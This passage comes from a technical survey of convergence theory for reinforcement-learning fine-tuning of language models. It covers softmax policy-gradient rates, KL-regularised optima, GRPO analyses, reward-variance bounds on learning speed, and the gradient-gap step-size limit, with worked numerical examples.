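$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

The bracket is the advantage of response $y$. The gradient is small if every advantage is small, as desired, but also if the responses with large advantages are very improbable. Gradient domination therefore doesn't carry over from probabilities to logits.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that expected reward converges to its maximum, provided that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Expected reward never falls when the steps are small, so it approaches a limit. Suppose, for contradiction, that some response has a reward above that limit. Its advantage stays positive while the gradient tends to zero, so its probability must tend to zero, which requires some logits to grow without bound. The technical part of the proof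 tracks the logits to show that this can't happen.

Text generation starts only from prompts, never halfway through a response, so it violates the theorem's condition on starting states. Treating the whole response as a single action avoids this problem but makes the number of possible actions enormous. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time to converge could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

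### The 1/t rate and its constant

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single prompt with a unique best response $y^*$, let $\delta_t$ be the shortfall after $t$ steps. The full gradient is at least as long as its component for $y^*$, so

$$\|\nabla V\|\ge\pi(y^*)\,\delta_t.$$

This is a weak, *non-uniform* kind of gradient domination, because the factor $\pi(y^*)$ changes during training and can be close to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward is smooth with $L=5/2$. A step of size $2/5$ then improves it by at least one fifth of the squared gradient. If $c$ is the lowest probability that $y^*$ has at any point in the run,

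$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\delta_t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac1{\delta_{t+1}}\ge\frac1{\delta_t}+\frac{c^2}{5},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2t}.$$

The constant $c$ is positive because $\pi(y^*)$ tends to 1 and a softmax never assigns zero probability. But the proof doesn't establish how small $c$ can be. If the policy starts uniform over $K$ responses, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses, so this bound is uninformative until $t$ reaches about $5\times10^{94}$.

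The bound is loose, but convergence time does depend on the starting point. Mei and colleagues simulate three responses with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best response. At the start of this slow run, the logit of the second-best response rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one, because the second-best response is five times as probable and its reward is nearly as high. Once the policy mostly gives the second-best response, the logit of the best one rises slowly, because its gradient is a low probability multiplied by an advantage of only about 0.1.

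Mei and colleagues also prove that, for step sizes up to 1, the shortfall is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best and second-best responses, so better analysis can't improve the $1/t$ rate.

### Learning times for one prompt

The one-logit example makes the wait explicit. Let the logit $z$ follow *gradient flow*, which means that $dz/dt$ equals the slope of the objective. (With a step size of 1, one unit of time is roughly one step.) The time between two values of $z$ is the integral of one over the slope. A success rate of $p=0.001$ corresponds to $z_0=-\log 999\approx-6.91$, and $p=1/2$ to $z=0$. For SFT, whose slope is $1-p=1/(1+e^z)$,

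$$T_{\text{SFT}}=\int_{z_0}^0(1+e^z)\,dz=\big[z+e^z\big]_{z_0}^0\approx7.9.$$

For expected reward, with slope $p(1-p)$,

$$T_{\text{reward}}=\int_{z_0}^0(2+e^z+e^{-z})\,dz=\big[2z+e^z-e^{-z}\big]_{z_0}^0\approx1{,}013.$$

Idealised GRPO divides this slope by the reward's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$T_{\text{GRPO}}=\int_{z_0}^0\big(e^{z/2}+e^{-z/2}\big)\,dz=\big[2e^{z/2}-2e^{-z/2}\big]_{z_0}^0\approx63.$$

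| Objective | 0.001 to 1/2 | One in a million to 1/2 | 1/2 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the good answer | 7.9 | 14.8 | 1,005 |
| Expected reward | 1,013 | about 1,000,000 | 1,013 |
| GRPO, idealised large group | 63 | 2,000 | 63 |

When the initial success rate $p_0$ is small, the training time needed to raise it grows like $\log(1/p_0)$ for SFT, $1/p_0$ for expected reward and $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ for idealised GRPO. Above a success rate of 1/2, SFT has no such advantage over expected reward, and both slow down as the errors disappear.

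The GRPO figures assume the algorithm divides by the true standard deviation. With groups of eight samples, nearly every group at $p=0.001$ contains no success and contributes no gradient, so the average slope is only about 2.6 times that of expected reward. The wait then grows like $1/p_0$ again.

Training can therefore converge globally and still take impractically long. In this example, the theorem guarantees only that every run reaches any success rate below 1 in finite time.

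### Answers that need several correct tokens

A policy can have a success rate of one in a thousand even when it is fairly likely to choose the right token at each step. Suppose a correct answer needs ten particular tokens in a row, and the policy picks each one with probability 1/2. The success rate is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. If each of the ten decisions has its own logit, the slope of expected reward in each logit is the success rate times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. Gradient flow on expected reward then takes about 580 units of time to reach a success rate of 1/2, while SFT on the correct answer takes about 16. With twenty tokens, gradient flow on expected reward takes more than 200,000 units and SFT takes about 31. SFT is faster because it corrects each token separately, while the reward arrives only when all the tokens are right.

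Agarwal and colleagues prove a harsher result for a chain of $H$ decisions with a reward only at the end. If the policy picks the right action with probability below 1/4 at every step, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are exponentially small in $H$. For $H=1{,}000$, their bound implies that the first and second derivatives are below $10^{-119}$, while the policy's value is below the maximum by at least an eighth of that maximum. Methods that use curvature to escape flat regions would therefore have almost no curvature to use.

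In these examples the policy starts out badly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that a benign start isn't enough. Their problem has at most three actions in each state, the policy starts out uniform, training starts in every state equally often, and gradients are exact. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, gradient ascent still needs at least

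$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall below 0.07, where $\eta$ is the step size and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

The double exponent comes from a chain of states in which the policy learns the best action in each state only after it has done so in earlier ones. Until then, the best action in the later state has a lower value under the current policy than the alternatives, so its probability falls and must recover from a lower level once the gradient favours it. Li and colleagues show that each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The construction is artificial, with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon, so these counts don't transfer to text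 generation, but it rules out a general polynomial bound for plain softmax policy gradients, even from a uniform start.

The *natural policy gradient* avoids this by rescaling the gradient so that each logit moves in proportion to the advantage, without the factor $\pi(y)$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, however many states and actions there are. In the one-logit example, it would take 6.9 units to raise the probability from 0.001 to 1/2. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, which descends from the natural gradient. However, the update needs the advantages even of responses that the policy has almost never sampled. These are known when gradients are exact, but language-model training has to estimate them from samples.

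### The KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the optimum and improves the objective's shape. For one prompt, $J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has one maximiser. Zhao finds it with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero makes $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equal to $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

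$$\pi^*_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into $J$ makes the reference cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta).$$

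The shortfall of any policy is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity as a lemma, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists it as a standard fact.

Training can be slow even when the optimal policy has a high success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference success rate of 0.001, the good answer has weight $0.001\times e^{10}\approx22.0$ and the bad one 0.999, so the optimum succeeds about 96% of the time. The reference policy's shortfall is about 0.31. But the penalty doesn't change the slope at the start, and gradient flow takes about 1,150 units of time to reach $p=1/2$, compared with 1,013 without it.

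With finite logits, the only stationary point of $J$ for a tabular policy is the optimum, because the derivative with respect to $\theta_y$ is $-\beta\,\pi(y)\big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*_\beta(y)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)\big]$, which is zero for every $y$ only if the two distributions are equal. Mei and colleagues prove geometric convergence for an *entropy bonus*, which rewards spread-out policies and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. The shortfall falls in proportion to $e^{-2\tau\eta ct}$, where $\tau$ is the size of the bonus and $c$ is now the lowest probability of *any* response during training. With $10^{47}$ possible responses, $c$ is at most $10^{-47}$, so the proven rate is too slow to be useful in practice. Even in the one-logit example with $\beta=0.1$, near the optimum the remaining distance in $z$ takes about 167 units to halve.

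The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Agarwal and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound by penalising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero and so keeps every action available. The usual penalty has the policy as its first argument and discourages dropping a response much less. If a policy that starts at the reference drops a good response with probability 0.001 and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ rises by about 0.0001.

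*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the optimal policy for generating text token by token. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and renormalises. Here $Q=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the reference model's continuations after that token. With $\beta=0.1$, a token that leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gets 23 times the weight of one that leaves none. To represent this policy, a network must therefore predict small differences in the chance of future success.

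The gap identity also splits by token, so that the shortfall is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences at each decision, weighted by how often the current policy reaches that decision. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses such a split in a problem where a policy must pass a gate before it can make a second decision. Errors in the second decision add to the shortfall in proportion to the probability of passing the gate. A policy that rarely starts a promising line of reasoning therefore loses little reward when it finishes that line badly, and gets little gradient for finishing it better.

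### Coverage by the base model

Learning times and KL-regularised optima both depend on *coverage*, the probability that the starting model gives to good responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum changes each response's reference probability by a factor between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.1$, the upper limit is about 22,000. A correct answer with a reference probability of one in a million can then reach only about 2%, however long training lasts. At zero probability the barrier is absolute. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that the objective is minus infinity for any policy that uses a response the reference rules out. (A softmax never rules one out completely.)

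Without a penalty there is no such ceiling, but good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee good coverage later. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the base model picks the best response with probability 1/6 and a worse but still rewarded one with probability 1/3. Many responses with zero reward share the remaining half. Under exact gradient ascent, probability moves away from the zero-reward responses, and the second-best response increases its lead over the best because it started with more probability. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, yet at one point the policy's coverage of the best response is exponentially worse than at the start.

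For autoregressive policies, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) makes coverage an explicit condition by considering prompts for which the sampling policy gives the first $i$ correct tokens a probability of at least $\alpha$. On those prompts, the average probability of getting the first $i$ tokens wrong falls roughly as $1/(\alpha\gamma^2T)$ after $T$ steps, multiplied by a factor that grows as such prompts become rarer. The margin $\gamma$ is one by which some setting of the weights separates correct tokens from incorrect ones. Training can thus improve the opening of an answer even if the sampling policy almost never completes it. This is one way to avoid the ten-token problem, but the guarantee implies little about tokens beyond the part that the samples cover.

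### Convergence theorems for GRPO

Theorems for GRPO differ in how much of the practical algorithm they keep. *VSPO* (2026) analyses an idealised version on a finite set of responses and proves that the steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grow only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In each step, the probability of a worse response relative to the best one shrinks by the factor

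$$\exp\!\Big[-\eta\big(1-\tfrac1G\big)\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_r}\Big],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in reward, $\sigma_r$ the reward's standard deviation and $G$ the group size. The factor $\pi(y)$ has gone, as in the natural policy gradient. With large groups and continuous time, this update takes the one-logit example from 0.001 to 1/2 in 1.5 units, whereas the ordinary logit gradient divided by the standard deviation takes 63. The fast rate thus depends on an update that practical GRPO does not compute.

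*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) keeps the clipping, the KL penalty and a reward made of several automatic checks. Its bound has a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, a variance term that grows with the number of checks and falls with group size, and a floor proportional to $\beta$. The proof follows the standard smoothness argument for stochastic gradient descent. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from smoothness and inserts the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate into the argument. Smoothness alone guarantees only a small gradient. A small gradient would imply a nearly optimal reward if uniform gradient domination held, but expected reward lacks that property.

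### Policies with shared parameters

In a network, the logits are functions $f_\theta(x,y)$ of shared weights. The gradient for one prompt becomes

$$\nabla_\theta V=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,y).$$

For a tabular policy, the vectors $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,y)$ are perpendicular, so the other terms in the gradient cannot cancel the term for the best response. Mei and colleagues used this to derive their inequality. With shared weights, the terms can cancel or outweigh one another, even if the logits are linear in the weights.

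For example, a policy might choose among three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0.9, using a single weight $w$ that sets their logits to $w$, 0 and $-w$. Its expected reward approaches 1 as $w$ grows, but the gradient is negative whenever $w$ is below about −0.16. Training from $w=-1$ therefore drives $w$ towards minus infinity, so the expected reward tends to 0.9 and the probability of the best response tends to zero. A tabular policy with the same starting probabilities would converge to the best response in the limit. The first step of the tabular convergence proof to fail here is the lower bound on the gradient, and the guarantee that the best response keeps some minimum probability fails too.

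When prompts share parameters, they can interfere with one another: an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) removes this interference by assuming that different prompts have perpendicular representations, and then proves separate convergence rates for each prompt under REINFORCE and GRPO. Real training prompts resemble one another, however, and developers rely on that resemblance for learning on one problem to carry over to others.

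Agarwal and colleagues obtain guarantees for natural policy gradients with restricted policies, including some neural ones. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and a second that doesn't shrink with more steps. The second term depends on how well the policy's features can fit the advantages. The distribution mismatch coefficient multiplies this fitting error, so poor coverage makes the term larger.

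The KL-regularised objective also loses its concavity in the network's weights. Averaging the probabilities of two policies usually gives a distribution that no setting of the weights produces, so concavity in the probabilities no longer rules out bad stationary points in the weights. The network may also be unable to represent the optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. The gap identity still holds because it depends only on the distributions. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) accordingly compares training methods by reward minus the KL penalty. For a fixed reward, reference and $\beta$, this ranks policies by their divergence from the optimum, even if nobody can compute the optimum.

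## Theorems on flat regions and step sizes in language models

The convergence proof for tabular policies does not cover neural networks. Theorists have had more success with narrower questions about language models, such as when training must be slow and how large a step can be before it does harm. The answers depend on the spread of rewards on a prompt and the difference between the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, both of which developers can estimate from samples.

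### Small gradients from low reward variance

Take one prompt, and let $V$ be the policy's expected reward on it. With $V$ as the baseline, the policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(r(y)-V)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. If $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is never longer than some constant $B$, then

$$\|\nabla V\|\;\le\;B\,\mathbb{E}|r(y)-V|\;\le\;B\,\sigma_r,$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward among the policy's own responses. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give score about the same, the gradient is small, however bad that score is. The *reward variance* $\sigma_r^2$ depends on the rewards and the policy. It is not the variance of the gradient estimates, which measures sampling noise.

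*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for any network that generates tokens through a softmax. For responses of $\ell$ tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient is at most $6\,\ell\,\Gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits. This is slightly looser than the bound above, because $B$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\ell\,\Gamma$, but it has the same consequence. The result also applies to PPO, because its clipped objective has the same gradient as expected reward at the start of each round of updates.

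Suppose a policy is equally likely to give two answers. The slope of expected reward in the policy's logit is 0.25 if a reward model scores the answers 1 and 0, and 0.025 if it scores them 1 and 0.9. The ranking is the same, but gradient flow takes ten times as long in the second case to reach any given probability of the better answer.

The bound implies that the gradient is small when reward variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because with shared weights the terms for different responses can cancel. Adam doesn't correct for the small gradients of low-variance prompts. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so those prompts still contribute little compared with the others.

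The 2023 paper looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small, older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its likely outputs received similarly low rewards. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under SFT. PPO also did worse relative to SFT on datasets with more low-variance prompts.

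Poor exploration could produce the same pattern, since a policy that never samples a good answer cannot estimate the gradient towards it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification problems small enough to compute the gradient exactly by summing over every label. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label per example. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one of those used in the first stage. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time to learn the right label grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma_r^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most as fast as $\log(1/\sigma_r)$ for SFT. This agrees with the learning times in the one-logit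 example, where the reward variance is close to the initial success rate.

### How long a flat region lasts

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the parameters cannot move quickly to a steeper region. A small initial gradient alone would not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once training begins.

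Without a KL penalty, a version of the argument for one prompt fits in a few lines. The gradient of the variance is $\mathbb{E}[(r-V)^2\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, whose length is at most $B\sigma_r^2$. Under gradient flow the parameters move at a speed of at most $B\sigma_r$. The variance therefore grows at a rate of at most $B^2\sigma_r^3$, which is equivalent to

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}\le\frac{B^2}{2}\,\sigma_r^2.$$

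If the standard deviation starts at $\sigma_0$, it takes at least $1/(B^2\sigma_0)$ units of time to double. Until then, the expected value of any reward bounded between −1 and 1 can rise no faster than $2B^2\sigma_0$ per unit of time. A gain of $g$ therefore takes at least $g/(2B^2\sigma_0)$ units of time. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, because it comes from how slowly the parameters move.

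The published theorem allows a KL penalty of any size and a whole set of training prompts. If $\bar v$ is the initial reward variance averaged over those prompts, the time to gain $g$ in any reward on any prompt satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\ell^2\,\Gamma^2}\;\bar v^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on $g$ and the strength of the penalty, and $\Gamma$ is now the largest value reached during the run. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

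The bound is far below the actual time in simple cases. In the one-logit example, the bound for raising the policy's success rate from 0.001 to 1/2 is 0.07 units, whereas gradient flow takes 1,013. The bound also assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. In principle, $\Gamma$ could grow during training and shorten the time needed, although the paper's experiments give no sign that it grows enough to matter.

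### Accuracy and variance in reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance also depends on the gaps between them, so a reward model can have high accuracy and low variance.

For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove that an inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily faster than a perfectly accurate one. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by a fixed amount, because the policy's likely responses get nearly equal scores. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but still raises the true reward quickly. It gives one excellent response a high score and all the others low scores,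 in reverse order of quality. The time it needs is at most proportional to one over the initial probability of the excellent response.

A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. The theorem therefore does not imply that accuracy is harmful. It also doesn't apply to best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Only the order of the scores affects which response is returned, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

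The right reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent responses, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that often produces the first response learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces the second response. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot capture this.

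To test the theory, they took ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxies. Five of these were reward models fitted to comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. They differed in how many of the comparisons involved the policy's own responses rather than responses from a public dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM itself with its score gaps compressed and its ranking intact. All the scores were on a common scale. The following values describe four of the proxies and ArmoRM before policy training:

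| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on compressed ArmoRM scores gained true reward more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a fitted proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall. After one pass, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average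 of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward, at 0.94.

### Objections to variance as a guide

In that experiment, accuracy alone had a correlation of −0.40 with the gain in true reward. This is not evidence that accurate reward models are generally worse, because the correlation comes from six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models.

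High variance can also speed up training in the wrong direction. A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train policies of up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the most true reward differed between starting policies, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

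Variance also depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Without a KL penalty, this rescaling affects plain gradient steps in the same way as multiplying the learning rate by 10, and it amplifies sampling noise as much as the signal. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends. If GRPO divides by the exact standard deviation, scores of 1 and 0.9 in the two-answer example give the same update as scores of 1 and 0. The theorems do not cover this division, and it is only a partial remedy because it also amplifies any errors in a reward model's scores when the real differences are small.

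How to train a reward model for higher variance is still an open question. One suggestion in the 2025 paper is to encourage wider score gaps during reward-model training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) raises the variance more directly, by adjusting the scores within each GRPO group while keeping their mean and order. This adjustment doesn't correct ranking errors, and if the algorithm still divides by the group's standard deviation, only the relative spacing of the scores changes.

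Another approach is to improve the accuracy measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it harms policy-gradient training, because some errors are harmless and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted accuracies usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so neither variance nor a better accuracy measure can yet replace a trial run.

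### The gradient gap

With pass-or-fail rewards, the reward variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, separate this factor from the rest of the gradient. Let $g^+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's correct responses and $g^-$ the average over its incorrect ones. The policy gradient identity gives $\nabla p=p\,g^+$ and, for failures, $-\nabla p=(1-p)\,g^-$. Therefore

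$$g^+-g^-=\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suk and Duan call this difference the *gradient gap*. It points in the same direction as the policy gradient but does not shrink merely because $p$ is near 0 or 1. In the one-logit example, it equals 1 at every success rate.

The gradient gap is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. To see what a step of finite size does, let the update be $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta w$, where $w$ has length at most 1, and let $\Delta(y)$ be the resulting change in $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The new success rate is the old one times the average of $e^{\Delta}$ over correct responses, and the same holds for the failure rate and incorrect responses. So the log-odds change by exactly

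$$\log\mathbb{E}^+[e^{\Delta}]-\log\mathbb{E}^-[e^{\Delta}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^+$ and $\mathbb{E}^-$ are averages over the old policy's correct and incorrect responses. When $\Delta$ is small, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^\Delta]$ is close to $\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$, with an error of the order of the largest $\Delta^2$. In turn, $\Delta$ is close to $\eta\,w\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, with an error of order $\eta^2$. Suk and Duan collect these errors into the inequality

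$$\big|\,\text{change in log-odds}-\eta\mu\,\big|\;\le\;(\Lambda+8B^2)\,\eta^2,\qquad \mu=w\cdot(g^+-g^-).$$

Here $B$ again bounds the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and $\Lambda$ bounds how fast that vector changes as the parameters move. The step size must satisfy $\eta\le1/(2\sqrt\Lambda)$. The *gap alignment* $\mu$ is large when the gap is long and the update points along it.

The expected gain is proportional to the step size and the possible error to its square. If $\mu$ is positive and

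$$\eta\le\frac{\mu}{2(\Lambda+8B^2)},$$

the error cancels at most half the gain, so the log-odds rise by at least $\eta\mu/2$. Let $M$ be the sum of $\eta\mu$ over $K$ such steps. Adding up the gains and converting back to probabilities gives

$$p_K\;\ge\;\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,e^{-M/2}}.$$

From a success rate of 10%, for example, a cumulative alignment of $M=10$ guarantees at least $0.1/(0.1+0.9e^{-5})$, or about 94%.

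If cumulative alignment and the sum of squared step sizes both stay bounded, the same inequality puts a ceiling on success. A policy that starts at 10% and can gain at most 2 in log-odds never exceeds 45%. (The published formula for this ceiling has the wrong sign in its exponent, but the inequality in the proof gives the correct one.)

The convergence theorem doesn't ensure that a particular network will accumulate enough alignment for the guarantee to apply. Suk and Duan also prove that, under the step-size condition, cumulative alignment grows without bound exactly when the success rate tends to 1, so it is close to being another measure of progress. Training can still take a long time when the success rate is low. Starting from a success rate of 0.001, a cumulative alignment of about 13.8 guarantees a success rate of 1/2, but in the one-logit example with a learning rate of 1, each early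 step adds only about 0.001.

### Oversized steps

Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update has positive alignment but the success rate still falls to zero. The policy has two parameters and three possible responses, one correct and two wrong. Raising the first parameter makes one wrong response more likely and the other less likely. Raising the second makes the correct response more likely.

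Training begins slightly to the left of centre, where the wrong response on that side is the more likely of the two wrong responses. Moving right makes that response less likely, so to first order it helps. But the step is too large and carries the policy just as far to the right of centre, where the other wrong response is as likely as the first one was. The next step returns the policy to the left, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The sideways moves cancel out, but each update also moves the policy slightly downward, which makes the correct response less likely. Over many steps, this drives the success rate to zero. With smaller steps in directions with the same minimum alignment, the success rate would instead converge to 1 at a geometric rate.

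The step sizes that cause the failure start at a constant times $\mu/(\Lambda+B^2)$, so the safe limit is correct up to constants. However, the updates in this construction lie more than 86 degrees from the gradient, and the paper overstates the result by presenting it as a failure of perfect update directions. The theorem shows that a direction can be good to first order and still do harm with a large step, but not that gradient ascent itself would collapse.

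When many prompts share parameters, though, an update computed on one prompt may be nearly perpendicular to the gradient gap of another. Suk and Duan simulated this using exact gradients and a policy that chose among 100 options after seeing a context of ten numbers. Across 500 evaluation contexts, the policy improved rapidly on some but not on others, and in some cases its performance fell towards zero. It improved fastest on contexts whose gradient gaps aligned with the training updates about as well as the training contexts' gaps did.

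### Response length and stagnation

Longer responses call for smaller steps, because $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens. If each token's gradient has length at most $b$, a response of $T$ tokens can have a gradient as long as $bT$, and the error term could grow like $T^2$. Suk and Duan obtain a better bound by using the order in which the policy generates tokens. Given the earlier tokens, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero, so the contributions partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. The error then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Leaving out constants and less important terms, a step is safe if

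$$\eta\;\lesssim\;\frac{\mu\,(1-p)}{T},$$

where $T$ is a typical response length. A token-level version of the collapsing example shows that the dependence on length is essentially unavoidable.

At a fixed learning rate, the effective step size is proportional to $\mu\sqrt{p(1-p)}/T$ for GRPO and to $\mu\,p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO. GRPO's steps therefore shrink as responses get longer, as required, while Dr. GRPO would need a lower learning rate for longer responses. This is an argument for GRPO's division by length, which Liu and colleagues criticised because it favours long wrong answers. But the analysis replaces each response's length with a typical length, and dividing every response's gradient by that typical length would shrink the steps as required without the bias.

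GRPO's steps exceed the safe limit as the success rate $p$ approaches 1. The ratio of step size to safe limit grows like $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why accuracy in practice stagnates below 100% at a fixed learning rate. This is only a hypothesis, because staying within the safe limit is sufficient for progress but not necessary, and their collapsing example does not depend on the factor $1-p$. In the one-logit example, idealised GRPO raises the success rate at every step, whatever the learning rate.

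They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. The runs lasted from 733 to 3,000 steps, with four prompts per step and four responses per prompt. Accuracy on held-out problems rose with estimated cumulative alignment along a curve similar to the predicted one. This is expected when steps are small, because the gradient gap is the gradient of the log-odds. They used only one learning-rate setting per dataset, so the runs do not test the step-size limit or the explanation for stagnation.

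### Groups without a learning signal

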